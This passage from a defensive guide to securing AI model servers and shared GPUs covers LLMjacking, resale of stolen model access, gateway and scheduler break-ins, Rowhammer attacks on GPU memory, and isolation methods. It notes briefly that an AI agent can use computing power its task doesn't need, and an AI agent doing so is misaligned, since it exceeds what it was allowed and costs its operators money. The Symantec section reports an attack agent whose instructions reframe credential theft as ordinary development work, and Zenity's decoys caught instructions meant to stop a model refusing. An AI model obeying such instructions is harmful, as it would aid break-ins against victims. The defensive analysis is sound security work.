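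Before resuming, the team has to remove the faulty machine, or the error may return, and find a checkpoint that the error didn't affect. If training is exactly repeatable, the team can rerun the steps between two stored checkpoints on healthy machines and compare the result with the later checkpoint. A mismatch means the error occurred between the two. If training isn't exactly repeatable, the team can evaluate the stored checkpoints from newest to oldest and resume from one saved well before the problem first appeared.

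## How do outsiders take over models and GPUs?

When a training run crashes, the team usually knows within minutes. When a stranger uses the same GPUs, the model keeps answering, only more slowly, and the first clear sign may be the bill. Outsiders get in by four routes:

| Route | Who profits | Who pays | Main controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen credentials for a paid model service | Thieves, resellers and their customers | The account's owner, unless the provider waives the bill | Short-lived credentials, secret scanning, limits on models and regions |
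| A self-hosted model left open | Anyone who finds it | The operator, in electricity or GPU rent and slower answers | A private network address and a login |
| A compromised gateway or job scheduler | Cryptocurrency miners, and thieves who use or sell the keys on it | The operator, and the owner of every account with a key on the machine | Patching, closed management pages, restricted outgoing traffic |
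| Stolen hardware | Thieves and dealers | The shipment's owner or its insurer | Checks on carriers and drivers |

### Stolen keys to paid models

The cloud-security company Sysdig coined the word LLMjacking in May 2024 for the use of stolen cloud credentials to access a victim's language models. It estimated that such an attack could cost the victim more than $46,000 a day. That September, Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) raised the figure to over $100,000 for Claude 3 Opus, a newer and more expensive model. Both figures are estimates of what an intruder could spend, not actual bills.

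Sysdig recorded more than 85,000 requests to Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosted models. They came in bursts, with 61,000 arriving within three hours on 11 July 2024, or more than five a second. An owner who checks costs once a day can therefore miss most of an attack while it is happening.

About 95% of the prompts were role-play, much of it sexual. One user was working on a chatbot project at a Russian university when Amazon and other companies had restricted their services in Russia. But Sysdig could read prompts only if the intruder had left the victim's logging on. Some intruders checked for logging first and avoided accounts that had it, so the sample leaves out the more careful ones.

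Other intruders deleted the logging configuration. Amazon's general audit log still recorded which model they used, but not the text. Intruders also switched on models that the victim had never enabled, so disabling a model doesn't protect it if the stolen credentials include permission to enable it.

### Other people's models at half price

By January 2026 thieves were selling this access openly. Cohen and Fogel (2026), in *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, describe a supply chain that they observed with decoy servers, which imitated badly configured AI services. They work for Pillar Security, a company that sells protection for AI systems. The operation had three stages:

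1. Scanners searched the internet for model servers that required no login.
2. Other machines tested what they had found, typically two to eight hours after a public scan. They tried placeholder keys, listed the available models and judged the quality of the answers.
3. A marketplace sold access to models from more than 30 providers at 40 to 60% below the normal price. It advertised on Discord and Telegram, and took cryptocurrency and PayPal.

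At those discounts, a customer pays $400 to $600 for usage that costs the victim $1,000. The seller has almost no computing costs, so nearly all of the payment is profit.

Cohen and Fogel connect the testing to the marketplace mainly through shared servers and timing. They recorded 35,000 attack sessions in 40 days, but that number doesn't measure the marketplace's business because, according to the longer version of their write-up, the sessions came from several groups. By late January, 60% of the traffic belonged to a separate campaign that was looking for MCP servers, which connect models to files, databases and other tools. Their average of 972 attacks a day is also too high, since 35,000 sessions in 40 days is 875 a day.

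Morin (2026), in *LLMjacking*, describes how resellers put many stolen accounts behind one relay, so that customers never see the keys. If one victim cancels a key, the relay can presumably switch to another, and the customers may not notice. Morin adds that buyers no longer need any technical skill.

### 175,000 open model servers

Ollama, the program with the Bleeding Llama flaw, has no login of its own. For *Silent Brothers*, researchers at the security company SentinelLABS worked with Censys, which scans the internet, to find Ollama servers that anyone could reach. They scanned repeatedly over 293 days and recorded each server's network and the models and functions it offered.

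The scans produced 7.23 million sightings of 175,108 servers in 130 countries. About 23,000 servers (13%) appeared more than 100 times each and accounted for nearly 76% of the sightings, while 36% appeared only once. A sighting means only that the scanner found the server, although SentinelLABS calls the sightings "activity".

The number open at any one time was probably much lower than 175,000:

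7,230,000 sightings ÷ 293 days ≈ 24,700 a day

If the scanner recorded each open server about once a day, only about 25,000 were open on a typical day. Servers in the core group averaged about 240 sightings each, which is consistent with this assumption.

SentinelLABS agrees with NewMaxx that Ollama is closed to the internet until someone changes a setting. Many of those who changed it may have been hobbyists, because 56% of the exposed servers were on the networks of telecom companies, which include home internet providers.

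Most of the models were small. The most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, and 72% of the model files used 4-bit numbers. At 4 bits per parameter, a model with 14 billion parameters takes up 7 GB, which fits on a gaming graphics card. A thief who wants the best answers will prefer a stolen key for a paid service over these models.

An open server can be dangerous if its model can take actions. More than 48% of the servers offered tool calling, which lets a model request actions such as running code or querying a database. If the insurer left its assistant open like this, a stranger could ask it to summarise customers' policies. The stranger would not need to break into the database, because the assistant already has permission to read it.

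### How much abuse there is

A scan shows which servers a stranger could use, but not whether anyone has used them. A scan that identifies servers by internet address can also count one machine several times, because a home connection's address may change from time to time. Some of the 175,000 may have been other researchers' decoys.

Decoys give better evidence of what attackers do. Kaspersky's *LLM raiders and how to repel them* describes a researcher's decoy AI server. The internet scanning service Shodan found it within three hours, and an hour later strangers began to ask what it could do. In a month it received more than 113,000 requests, but only about 26,000 (23%) were aimed at AI functions. Even a request aimed at AI functions may only ask for a list of models, which does not run up a bill.

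Between March and May 2026, Zenity Labs observed three separate operators using its decoy Ollama and LiteLLM servers to supply the model for their own tools. Two of the tools were programs that look for ways into other people's systems. The third was a coding agent with instructions meant to stop the model from refusing requests.

These experiments show that strangers find and use open models. They don't measure how often real servers are abused, so multiplying 175,000 by a daily cost wouldn't give a meaningful total. For an individual operator, the three hours matter more than the total because they leave little time to correct a mistake.

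### An attack agent that runs on stolen models

In the summer of 2026, the operators of an attack agent mistook a decoy run by the security company Symantec for a working model. They sent it the agent's complete instructions, with everything a model would need to plan a break-in. According to Poireault (2026), in *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*, the agent could take up to 100,000 actions without human approval. It was supposed to find targets, break into them, steal credentials and install cryptocurrency miners.

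The agent needs a model for every decision, and the operators wanted someone else to pay for it. Suppose each step uses 10,000 tokens at $3 per million:

100,000 × 10,000 tokens × $3 ÷ 1,000,000 = $3,000

The victim would pay this amount for one full run. The operators also stay anonymous, since the provider sees the victim's account. If the provider closes accounts used in attacks, it may close the victim's.

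The instructions described about 74 tools. They also told the model to treat reading passwords and keys as ordinary development work, according to *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026). Many AI programs accept requests in the same format, so one scanner can look for self-hosted models, company gateways and forgotten test systems at once.

Symantec's decoy didn't run any of the tools, so the capture shows what the operators planned but not how well the plan worked. Symantec found no new techniques in the capture, but the use of the stolen model has changed since 2024. Most of the intruders Sysdig watched wanted to chat with the model, while this agent uses it to find the next victim.

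### Break-ins at gateways and schedulers

A gateway is a more valuable target than a single model, because it holds the keys to every model behind it. Microsoft (2026) investigated a break-in at a LiteLLM gateway that was open to the internet. The intruder probably used CVE-2026-42271, a flaw that lets a logged-in user run commands on the server. A second flaw, in a library that LiteLLM depends on, can let an outsider skip the login.

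The intruder first read the gateway's environment variables, which contained the model providers' keys, the gateway's master key and the login for its database. They used that login to copy the keys stored in the database, including those the gateway had issued to its users. They also installed a miner, removed other miners' scheduled tasks and left themselves a way back in.

The miner was a type that runs on a server's main processor. A gateway without a GPU can therefore still be used for mining, and GPU readings would show nothing unusual.

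In a second case, the intruder broke into RAGFlow, a program that finds documents for a model to use. Hidden code they added to its start-up files captured each new provider key when a user entered it in the settings. Replacing the stolen keys would not have ended the theft, because the intruder would have received the replacements too. The operator has to rebuild the server from clean software before replacing the keys.

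The third target was Kestra, a scheduler that runs jobs automatically. Microsoft believes that the intruder used a flaw to bypass the login. The intruder didn't need another flaw to run their own programs, because running programs is a scheduler's normal function. This installation also had access to the software that controlled the other containers on the machine, so the intruder could read those containers' environment variables as well. They then started a miner.

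Ray, an open-source scheduler that spreads AI jobs over many machines, carries a similar risk. In 2024 the security company Oligo described a campaign called ShadowRay, in which attackers used internet-exposed Ray clusters to mine cryptocurrency and steal credentials. The job interface required no login, so anyone who could reach it could run programs on the clusters, including on their GPUs. Ray's developers disputed that this was a flaw, because they had designed Ray for closed networks.

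### A botnet with a poem for an address book

The largest known campaign against AI servers in 2026 was a botnet, a network of hijacked computers under one attacker's control. Black Lotus Labs, the research team at the network company Lumen, named the botnet's malware PoeLLM. In *Cryptomining botnet hides C2 addresses in GitHub poem, infects over 3,400 servers*, Markovic (2026) reports that most victims ran vulnerable versions of AI programs such as LiteLLM and Ollama. Hundreds of others ran a PDF converter or a tool for software developers. Most victims were in the United States and Western Europe.

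Hijacked machines in a botnet get commands from a server, and defenders often stop the botnet by blocking that server's address. PoeLLM's operator hid the address in a poem on GitHub, a site where developers share code. The malware takes four words from fixed places in the poem and looks up a number for each. The four numbers form the address. The operator can move to a new server by changing the words.

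Kapko (2026), in *PoeLLM malware has assembled a sweeping botnet*, quotes a Black Lotus Labs engineer who says that many of the botnet's controlling servers never appeared in shared security databases. The botnet also uses its victims' machines to scan and attack other servers. If a company's gateway is hijacked, attacks on others can therefore come from the company's own addresses.

The operator's known income comes from cryptocurrency mining. Tom's Hardware's *Cryptomining malware used poetry to infect more than 3,400 servers, researchers say* reports that most of the first 900 victims had been in contact with a Russian mining service. The malware can run other programs, so the operator could also use the victims' models or steal their keys, but Black Lotus Labs was still investigating whether this had happened. The 3,400 infected servers are evidence of cryptojacking on machines that run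 AI software, but not yet of LLMjacking on the same scale.

### Hardware stolen on the road

Outsiders can take over GPUs by stealing them, and in 2026 thieves often did so between the factory and the data centre. Tom's Hardware's *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit* cites an NBC report that thieves had stolen more than $100 million of computing and related equipment in transit since June, and gives $38 million for one incident in Reno. Rogelberg (2026), in *Thieves stole an Nvidia-branded truck filled with just 20,000 pounds of sand*, puts the problem at $150 million. Brink (2026), in *$11.4 million in NVIDIA hardware vanishes during shipment from California to Texas*, reports that police in Oakland were investigating the disappearance in November of a shipment reportedly worth that amount. New GPUs contain no weights or conversations, so the loss is money and time, and encryption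 doesn't help. Thieves have broken into shipping accounts and faked GPS signals, so a buyer should confirm the carrier and driver by a separate phone call as well as using a tracker. The contract should also state who bears the loss if the hardware is stolen before delivery.

### A private address and a login

The insurer's clerks use the assistant only from the company's network, so the inference server doesn't need a public address. Some addresses, including all those that begin with 10, are reserved for private networks, and routers on the public internet don't forward traffic to them. The insurer can give the inference server one of these addresses and set its firewall to accept connections only from the gateway. The clerks connect to the gateway, and anyone working from home first joins the company's network through an encrypted link.

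The gateway has to check who is sending each request, because a private address doesn't stop an intruder who has taken over a clerk's laptop. Each person or program should have its own login, so that the insurer can cancel one without affecting the others. The insurer should also replace any default or sample keys, since the testers in Operation Bizarre Bazaar tried those among the first.

A service needs a private address even if it requires a login. Flaws in LiteLLM and Kestra allowed outsiders to get past the login. The management pages of a gateway, scheduler or database are especially risky to expose, so only a few administrators' machines should be able to reach them.

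Developers often open a server to the internet for an afternoon of testing and forget to close it. Shodan can find such a server in three hours, so the insurer should check its addresses from outside its own network after every change rather than wait for an annual audit.

### Credentials that expire

An API key in a settings file can work for years, for its owner and for anyone who has copied it. With short-lived credentials, a program on the insurer's cloud server gets access to a hosted model in three steps:

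1. The cloud platform gives the program a signed statement of which server it is running on.
2. The program shows this statement to the cloud's login service, which looks up what that server may do and issues a credential that lasts for an hour.
3. The program uses the credential and requests a new one before it expires.

Nobody has to store a permanent secret on the server. At Sysdig's first estimate, the difference for a copied credential could be large:

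$46,000 ÷ 24 ≈ $1,900 for one hour

$46,000 × 30 = $1.38 million for a month

A credential that expires within the hour is hard to resell. But an intruder who is still on the server can keep requesting new credentials, just as they could keep requesting data keys from a key management service, so the operator also has to remove the intruder.

Some model providers issue only long-lived keys. The insurer can keep the provider's key on the gateway and give each team a separate key that works only there. Microsoft recommends this, with a spending limit on each team's key, and advises operators to keep the provider's key in a managed secrets store instead of an environment variable. An intruder who controls the gateway might still be able to request the provider's key from the store, but the store can log the request. If the provider allows it, the insurer should also restrict the key to the insurer's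 own network addresses, so that a copy won't work elsewhere.

### Finding keys before a thief does

Keys end up where nobody meant to put them. PocketOS's agent found its token in an unrelated file, and DeepSeek's logs contained API keys. A secret scanner is a program that searches for exposed keys. Many providers begin their keys with a fixed set of letters, which makes them easy to recognise. For other keys, the scanner looks for long strings that are too random to be words, which produces more false alarms.

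The best time to scan is before a developer saves code to a shared store, because the scanner can still block the save. A second scan should cover everything already there, including old versions. A key deleted from the current version of a file remains in the history, where anyone with access to the code can find it. The insurer should also scan logs, container images and shared documents.

If a scanner finds a working key, the insurer has to cancel it with the provider and issue a new one. It should then check the provider's usage records back to the day the key first appeared, because the scan doesn't show whether someone else found it earlier.

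### Limits on models and regions

A stolen credential can often give an intruder more access than its owner needed. The insurer uses one model in one region (a group of data centres in the same area), but its cloud account may allow dozens of models in many regions. Cloud companies often limit usage separately for each region, so an intruder with access to ten regions can spend up to ten times as much as in one.

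The insurer can set a rule for its whole cloud organisation that blocks requests outside the chosen region or for unapproved models. The rule should also prevent anyone from enabling models or switching off prompt logging, the two changes that Sysdig saw intruders make. It has to be set above the account that runs the assistant, because otherwise a thief with that account's administrator password could remove it.

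Some services send requests to another region when the first is busy, so the insurer should test the rule before relying on it. The thief can still use the approved model, but the loss is smaller and spending caps can limit it.

### Updating without installing malware

PoeLLM's operator began scanning for LiteLLM servers in May 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that a fix for the flaw the operator most likely used had been available since April. Many of the victims could probably have avoided the attack by updating promptly. A company can only update programs it knows it has, so the inventory is useful here too.

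But updates can be dangerous too. *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that in October 2026, attackers used stolen GitHub login tokens to publish malicious versions of LiteLLM through two official channels, PyPI and Docker. Operators who automatically installed every new version could have put malware on the machine that holds all their model keys.

The insurer can handle this by treating urgent and ordinary updates differently. If attackers are already using a flaw, it should install the fix within a day or two, or disconnect the program until it can. Ordinary updates can wait a week or so on an isolated test machine, which gives other people time to discover a malicious release. The insurer should record the hash of the version it approves and install only files that match it. This check stops a different file from replacing the approved one later,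 but the approved release could still be malicious.

### Restricting outgoing traffic

An intruder needs outgoing connections to fetch malware, send out stolen keys and reach a mining service. An inference server needs very few outgoing connections, since it just answers the gateway and occasionally loads a model from storage. The gateway has to reach its database, the login service and any outside model providers. The insurer can list these destinations and block all others.

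A list of allowed destinations works better than a list of forbidden ones. Cohen and Fogel recommend blocking the addresses used by Operation Bizarre Bazaar, which is easy but stops working when the operators move. PoeLLM's operator could move by changing four words in the poem on GitHub that gives the malware its server's address. A list of allowed destinations would still block the new server, even if the list included GitHub and the malware could read the poem.

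The firewall should be outside the server it protects, because an intruder with root access can change the rules on the server. The malware in the LiteLLM break-in had three programs for sending out what it stole, in case one was missing or blocked, but all three would have had to pass the same outside firewall. The insurer should also control which name servers its machines can use, since an intruder can hide small amounts of data in the website names that a machine looks up.

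These rules don't help if the intruder can collect the data through a service that is open to the internet. In the Kestra case, the intruder saved what they had found in the scheduler's own storage. Anyone who could still reach the scheduler from the internet might have been able to read it there without making a connection the rules forbid.

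## How are customers who share GPUs kept apart?

The insurer's gateway and firewall keep outsiders away from its GPUs, but they don't protect tenants from one another, because every tenant is allowed to run programs on the shared hardware.

The insurer's 140 GB model fills most of two H100s, which leaves little room for other customers. Sharing makes more sense for small jobs. The model that turns questions into embeddings might need only 8 GB and work for a fraction of a second at a time, which would leave most of an 80 GB card idle.

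### Five ways to share

The simplest method is time-slicing, in which the GPU runs one program for a few milliseconds, pauses it and runs the next. Each program has its own page tables, which translate the addresses it uses into physical locations in GPU memory. A program can't normally reach another's data, because its page tables don't point to it. But all the programs share the same physical memory, and often nothing stops one of them from filling it.

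NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS) is a software partition that runs several programs at the same time. An administrator can cap how much of the processor and memory each program uses. Each program keeps its own page tables, but a serious error in one can stop all the others.

NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), available mainly on data-centre cards, uses hardware to divide a card into as many as seven parts. Each part has its own processor cores, cache, memory controllers and section of memory. Heavy use of one part therefore has little effect on the speed of jobs in the others, and most faults stay inside one part.

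A cloud company can also give a whole GPU to one customer's virtual machine. The main processor's input-output memory management unit (IOMMU), a circuit that limits which parts of main memory a device can reach, then confines the GPU to that virtual machine's memory. The most expensive method is to rent the whole server to one customer.

A program can learn something about a neighbour's program without reading its memory, by timing its own work and inferring from the delays what the other is doing. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier attacks that extracted details of neural networks from such side effects, and one, NVBleed, that used the connections between separate GPUs. It also cites a 2023 paper by Zhang and colleagues that challenges MIG's isolation. MIG partitions shared a store of recent address translations, which two cooperating programs could use to signal to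 each other. This is mainly a way to smuggle data past a firewall, since it needs a program on both sides.

### The price of unused capacity

At $3 an hour, an H100 costs about $2,190 a month. Ten jobs of 8 GB each fit in its memory if they take turns or use MPS. With MIG only seven fit, because the smallest partition has 10 GB and there can be at most seven. That leaves 24 of the 80 GB unused:

$2,190 ÷ 10 = $219 per job

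$2,190 ÷ 7 ≈ $313 per job

| Method | Memory | Compute | Faults | Timing leaks | Monthly cost of one 8 GB job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking turns | Own page tables, shared chips | A turn for each program | An uncorrectable memory error can stop everyone | Likely | $219 |
| Software partitions (MPS) | Own page tables, shared chips | Optional caps | One program's error can stop everyone | Likely | $219 |
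| Hardware partitions (MIG) | Own section and controllers | Own cores | Mostly stay in one partition | Few, but cooperating programs can signal | $313 |
| Virtual machine with its own GPU | Own card | Own card | A host failure stops everyone on the server | Possible through links between cards | $2,190 |
| Whole server with eight GPUs | Own server | Own server | Affect one customer | Very few | $17,520 |

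These prices assume that every place is taken. MIG also wastes processing power when demand is uneven, because a busy partition can't use an idle one's cores. Programs that take turns avoid this waste because the GPU skips idle ones.

### A container that took over its host

Customers who share a GPU often run their programs in containers on the same host. NVIDIA's Container Toolkit software connects those containers to the GPU. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes a flaw in the toolkit, CVE-2025-23266, which NVIDIA disclosed in July 2025 with a severity of 9.0 out of 10.

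When a container started, the toolkit ran a helper program on the host with full permissions. The helper accepted settings from the container's image, and one of these settings could make it load code from the image. Anyone who supplied a malicious image could therefore gain root access to the host and read or change the data and models of every other customer on it.

The flaw affected all versions of the toolkit up to 1.17.7, although versions before 1.17.5 were vulnerable only in one mode. Version 1.17.8 fixed it. Wiz also lists the GPU Operator, which installs the toolkit on clusters of machines, as affected up to version 25.3.1. Anyone who couldn't update at once could switch off the helper instead. Wiz estimated that the flaw affected "thousands of organizations".

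The malicious code arrives inside a container image, so taking a server off the internet would not have prevented the attack. Wiz therefore advised operators to start with hosts that run images from public or untrusted sources. It had found a similar flaw in the same toolkit a year earlier, and had reached customers' data at the cloud services Replicate and DigitalOcean through other container flaws. Wiz recommends that operators assume containers will fail and put at least one stronger barrier, such as a virtual machine, between customers.

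MIG divides the GPU but not the host, so a customer with a private MIG partition could still have escaped from their container. If each customer's container had run in a separate virtual machine, the attacker would have gained control only of their own virtual machine.

### Changing memory without touching it

A memory chip stores each bit as an electrical charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. If a program reads one row many times in quick succession, charge can leak from the rows beside it until some of their bits flip. Researchers call this Rowhammer. Page tables don't prevent it, because the program only reads memory that it is allowed to read.

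In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) were the first to flip bits in the memory of a discrete graphics card. They used an RTX A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6, a common type of graphics memory. Some cloud companies also rent out this card. They produced only eight flips in four banks (sections of memory), but a single flip in the exponent of one weight reduced the accuracy of each of five image-recognition models by 56% to 80%.

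The attacker can damage another customer's data only if it is in the same memory bank as their own, which can happen when customers take turns on a GPU. Lin and colleagues say Google's Kubernetes service, which manages containers, allows this kind of sharing.

In 2026 three teams aimed at the page tables, which NVIDIA's GPUs keep in the same memory as users' data. One flipped bit in a page number makes an address lead somewhere else. If the bit is worth 4,096 and each page holds 4 KB, the address moves by:

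4,096 × 4 KB = 16 MB

An attacker who can make an address point to one of their own page tables can rewrite that table to reach all of the GPU's memory. Lin and colleagues used GPUBreach to copy a language model's weights and to read secret encryption keys that another program was using.

An attacker can try to take over the host from the GPU. The attacks in *GDDRHammer* (Hu, Brown and colleagues) and *GeForge* (Wan, Guo and colleagues) gained access to the host's main memory, but only with the IOMMU switched off. Schneier (2026), in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*, notes that many machines' start-up settings leave it off by default. GPUBreach worked with the IOMMU on. The IOMMU has to let the GPU reach a few areas of main memory that belong to the GPU's driver, and the driver trusted the data there. The GPUBreach team changed that data to make the driver overwrite protected memory,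 and gained root access.

| Attack | GPUs with bit flips | Error correction | IOMMU | What the team achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer (2025) | RTX A6000 | Off | Not involved | Damaged models |
| GDDRHammer (2026) | GDDR6 cards, including the RTX A6000 | Off | Off | Read and changed the host's memory |
| GeForge (2026) | RTX 3060 and RTX A6000 | Off or absent | Off | Root access to the host, shown on the RTX 3060 |
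| GPUBreach (2026) | RTX A6000 | Off | On | Root access to the host |
| GPUThor (2026) | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000 | On, tested on the A6000 | On with one kind of error, off with another | Root access to the host |

Reports disagree about how much control GDDRHammer gives an attacker. According to heise online's *GPUBreach*, it does not lead to a root shell, a command window with full control of the machine. But Schneier quotes one of its inventors, who describes the result as "complete compromise of the machine". The difference hardly matters to a defender, because an attacker who can change any part of main memory can gain root access.

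GPUBreach also depends on unified memory, which automatically moves data between the GPU and main memory. Operators can't always switch this feature off because some programs need it. The attack applies to MPS, but not when several virtual machines take turns on one card through NVIDIA's vGPU software, because unified memory is off in that setup. Whether the attack would work against MIG or confidential computing is unknown.

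Giving a virtual machine its own GPU also limits the damage, because the driver that GPUBreach attacks runs inside the customer's virtual machine. The customer is usually already the administrator there. To reach anyone else, the attacker would also have to escape the virtual machine.

### What error correction changes

The first four attacks needed error correction to be off or absent. Cards like the A6000 can store one extra byte for every 16 bytes of data, which lets them correct one flipped bit and detect two, as server memory does. This takes up 6.25% of the memory, or 3 GB of the A6000's 48 GB, and can slow the card by up to 10%. Lin and colleagues found two cloud companies that offered A4000 or A6000 cards with error correction off by default.

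In August 2026 the same research group showed in *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) that error correction isn't enough. They found a way to read the chosen rows much more often without triggering the memory's built-in defences. With error correction off, they produced about 377,000 flips per gigabyte on an A5000, compared with GPUHammer's 16 on an A6000. With that many flips, two or three sometimes fall in the same 16 bytes.

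They then switched on error correction on an A6000 and attacked four banks. They caused 94 errors that the card detected but could not correct. Each one stopped every program on the card until someone reset it. On average they produced 23.5 such errors in a day of attacking one bank, or about one an hour. If each repair takes 0.3 hours, the share of time lost is:

0.3 ÷ (24/23.5 + 0.3) ≈ 23%

A hostile tenant could therefore keep a shared card out of service for more than five hours a day. The card also retires a damaged memory row after each of these errors, and flags itself as defective when a bank has no spare rows left. Reaching that point took less than 18 hours, so one customer could leave the provider with many cards to replace.

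Lin and colleagues used two kinds of error to take over the host. When three bits flip in one group, the card's error correction can treat them as a single flip and change the wrong bit. The attack then continues as it would without error correction, and this worked with the IOMMU on. When two bits flip, the card detects the error but takes up to 10 milliseconds to stop the program, which was long enough to take over a host with the IOMMU off.

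Finding suitable bit flips took about four days, and the attack took less than two minutes. The method that works with the IOMMU on is less well tested, because it relies on the only triple error the team found with error correction on. The A6000 is the only model on which the team showed the takeover working with error correction on, because the cloud company that rented them the other three gave them no way to switch it on. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* gives the impression that the takeover worked on all four models with error correction on. The Next Web also reports that the team planned to publish their code on 15 November 2026, so operators should assume that attackers now have it.

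### Cards with stacked memory

The H100 and most other large data-centre GPUs use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks memory chips on top of each other. None of these five teams reported bit flips on a GPU with HBM. In the GPUThor tests, Lin and colleagues found none on an A30, which has an older version called HBM2. They also found none on the A10, L4, L40 and RTX 4090, or on the newer Ada generation of workstation cards.

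This is good news for most AI companies, but it doesn't prove that their cards are safe, because the tests covered 1 GB of memory on each card and used methods developed for the vulnerable ones. Lin and colleagues also cite laboratory tests in which about 20,000 activations of a row were enough to flip bits in HBM2 chips. Those tests used special equipment to control the chips directly, whereas a program on a GPU first has to get past the card's caches and built-in defences.

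The A100, an HBM card from the same generation as the A6000, uses a similar kind of error correction. Lin and colleagues argue that triple flips would also defeat it, but nobody has shown how to cause them on the A100. The A100 and later data-centre cards can usually confine an uncorrectable error to the program that encountered it, which would make it harder for one tenant to stop everyone else's work.

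Newer memory also has error correction inside the chips. According to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*, it switches on automatically in Hopper (the H100's generation) and Blackwell cards that have it. Similar protection has failed against Rowhammer in ordinary server memory.

A lasting fix needs new hardware. One option is Refresh Management, which gives a memory chip extra time to restore the charge in threatened rows. But *Not so Refreshing* describes attacks that exploit timing leaks from this feature in graphics memory. A chip could therefore be safer from tampering but still reveal something about another customer's activity.

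### How NVIDIA and the cloud companies responded

NVIDIA confirmed the GPUHammer problem in 2025 and recommended error correction. In a notice that July, quoted in The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026), the company said the researchers had shown that error correction "mitigates the Rowhammer problem", which was correct for the attacks known at the time. The GPUBreach team told NVIDIA about its attack in November 2025, and the company replied that it might update the notice.

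The team also informed Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Google paid a reward of $600. heise online compares this with the $43,000 that Google sometimes pays for a serious flaw in its Chrome browser, and concludes that the company doesn't consider the danger particularly high. The reward could also be small because Google rents out few of the affected cards. The paper mentions no response from Amazon or Microsoft.

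NVIDIA published advice in August 2026 in response to GPUThor. According to a summary by OSG (2026), a consortium that pools computers for research, NVIDIA recommends using error correction and the IOMMU together, choosing data-centre cards where security matters more, watching for memory errors and unexpected resets, and reviewing who shares each GPU. NVIDIA also says that a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the route to the host. The GPUThor results are less encouraging, because the triple error led to root access with the IOMMU on. OSG adds that updating the driver does not fully solve the problem.

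The researchers go further than NVIDIA and, according to The Hacker News, advise providers not to let different customers share a GPU at all. This advice is expensive to follow because a provider that sells GPU time by the hour earns more from a card when several customers share it.

### Data left behind by the last customer

An attacker doesn't need to break any barrier if the previous user's data is still in memory. In January 2024 Tyler Sorensen and Heidy Khlaaf described LeftoverLocals, a flaw in GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination. The affected GPUs didn't clear the small areas of fast working memory next to their cores between programs, so a second program could read what the first had left there.

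About 5.5 MB leaked each time an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT ran a piece of a program. A language model with 7 billion parameters runs many such pieces for each answer, so about 181 MB leaked per answer, enough to reconstruct it accurately. NVIDIA's GPUs did not have this flaw, and the other manufacturers released fixes for many of their devices.

A provider has to clear the GPU's main memory as well before a card goes to a new customer. The H100's memory can take in about 3,350 GB per second, so overwriting all of it with zeros takes almost no time:

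80 GB ÷ 3,350 GB per second ≈ 0.024 seconds

The server's main memory and disks need clearing too, since the inference server may have moved parts of the KV cache there. If the provider has encrypted the disks with a separate key for each customer, it can destroy that customer's key instead of overwriting the disks.

A customer who controlled the whole machine may also have changed the card's stored settings. In the GPUThor experiments, researchers altered these settings so the card would keep using damaged memory rows. The provider should therefore reinstall the card's firmware and settings from a trusted copy before the next customer arrives.

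None of this separates customers who send their questions to the same inference server. Their requests all run as one program on the GPU, so the driver doesn't clear memory between them. The serving program itself has to prevent one customer's KV cache from being used in another's answer.

### Which method to choose

Teams within one company can usually share a GPU by running their work in separate containers. The main risks are accidents and curious colleagues, and the company can discipline anyone who attacks another team. Taking turns on the GPU is good enough for experiments, while MIG suits a service that has to stay fast when other teams are using the GPU heavily. The insurer could put its embedding model in one MIG partition and let its analysts use the rest of the GPU.

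The company should run only container images that it has built or approved, and keep the Container Toolkit up to date. For workstation cards with GDDR6 memory, it should turn on both error correction and the IOMMU. Teams that handle medical claims, run untested code from the internet or let an AI agent run programs should each have their own virtual machine and GPU.

A provider that sells GPU time to strangers can't rely on their good behaviour, and a container alone is too weak a barrier. Each customer should have a virtual machine with its own data-centre GPU, which the provider clears before and after use. For an 8 GB job, this costs seven times as much as a MIG partition. Customers who can't afford that could use a MIG partition inside their own virtual machine. This would still separate them from the host, but nobody has publicly tested MIG against GPUBreach.

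Secret weights belong on whole servers that run no one else's programs, because someone who copies them once has them for good. TEE.fail showed that even with confidential computing, the owner has to trust whoever can physically reach the machines. A whole server is also less wasteful for a large model than for a small job. The AI company that serves the insurer could run four copies of a 140 GB model on eight H100s, leaving no GPU unused.

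## How is misuse of GPUs noticed and limited?

Firewalls and partitions don't prevent misuse by people and programs that already have access. A customer who rents a whole server can't disturb other customers, but can still use it to mine cryptocurrency and never pay the bill. A careless customer may leave a program running in a loop, and an employee may run private jobs at night. An intruder can log in with a stolen password, and an AI agent can use computing power that its task doesn't need. The operator can limit how much computing power each of them uses and try to notice misuse quickly.

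An ordinary account is enough to upload cryptocurrency mining code to a public AI site. *Your Space is My Zone* (2026) examined AI apps that users had uploaded to such sites and found mining code in 43 of them, 42 on Hugging Face and one on Replicate. The Replicate app was presented as an image enlarger and was set up to run on A100 GPUs at its users' expense.

### Requests that exhaust capacity or budget

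OWASP is an open-source community whose lists of risks many security teams use as checklists. Its entry *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* covers applications that let users run a model excessively and without control. This can slow a service down, stop it, or lead to "denial of wallet", in which an attacker sends so many requests that the owner can't afford the bill. The entry also covers copying a model by training another one on its answers.

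Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* reports that unbounded consumption rose from tenth in OWASP's 2025 list to sixth in the 2026 edition. OWASP (2026) says the new edition draws on thousands of real incidents, but a rank doesn't show how often the problem occurs or what it costs.

Nobody has to intend any harm. Suppose an agent gets stuck and keeps retrying. Each step adds 2,000 tokens to its history, and the model rereads the whole history every time. At $3 per million tokens, the cost is:

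2,000 × (100 × 101 ÷ 2) = 10.1 million tokens, or about $30, for 100 steps

2,000 × (500 × 501 ÷ 2) = 250.5 million tokens, or about $750, for 500 steps

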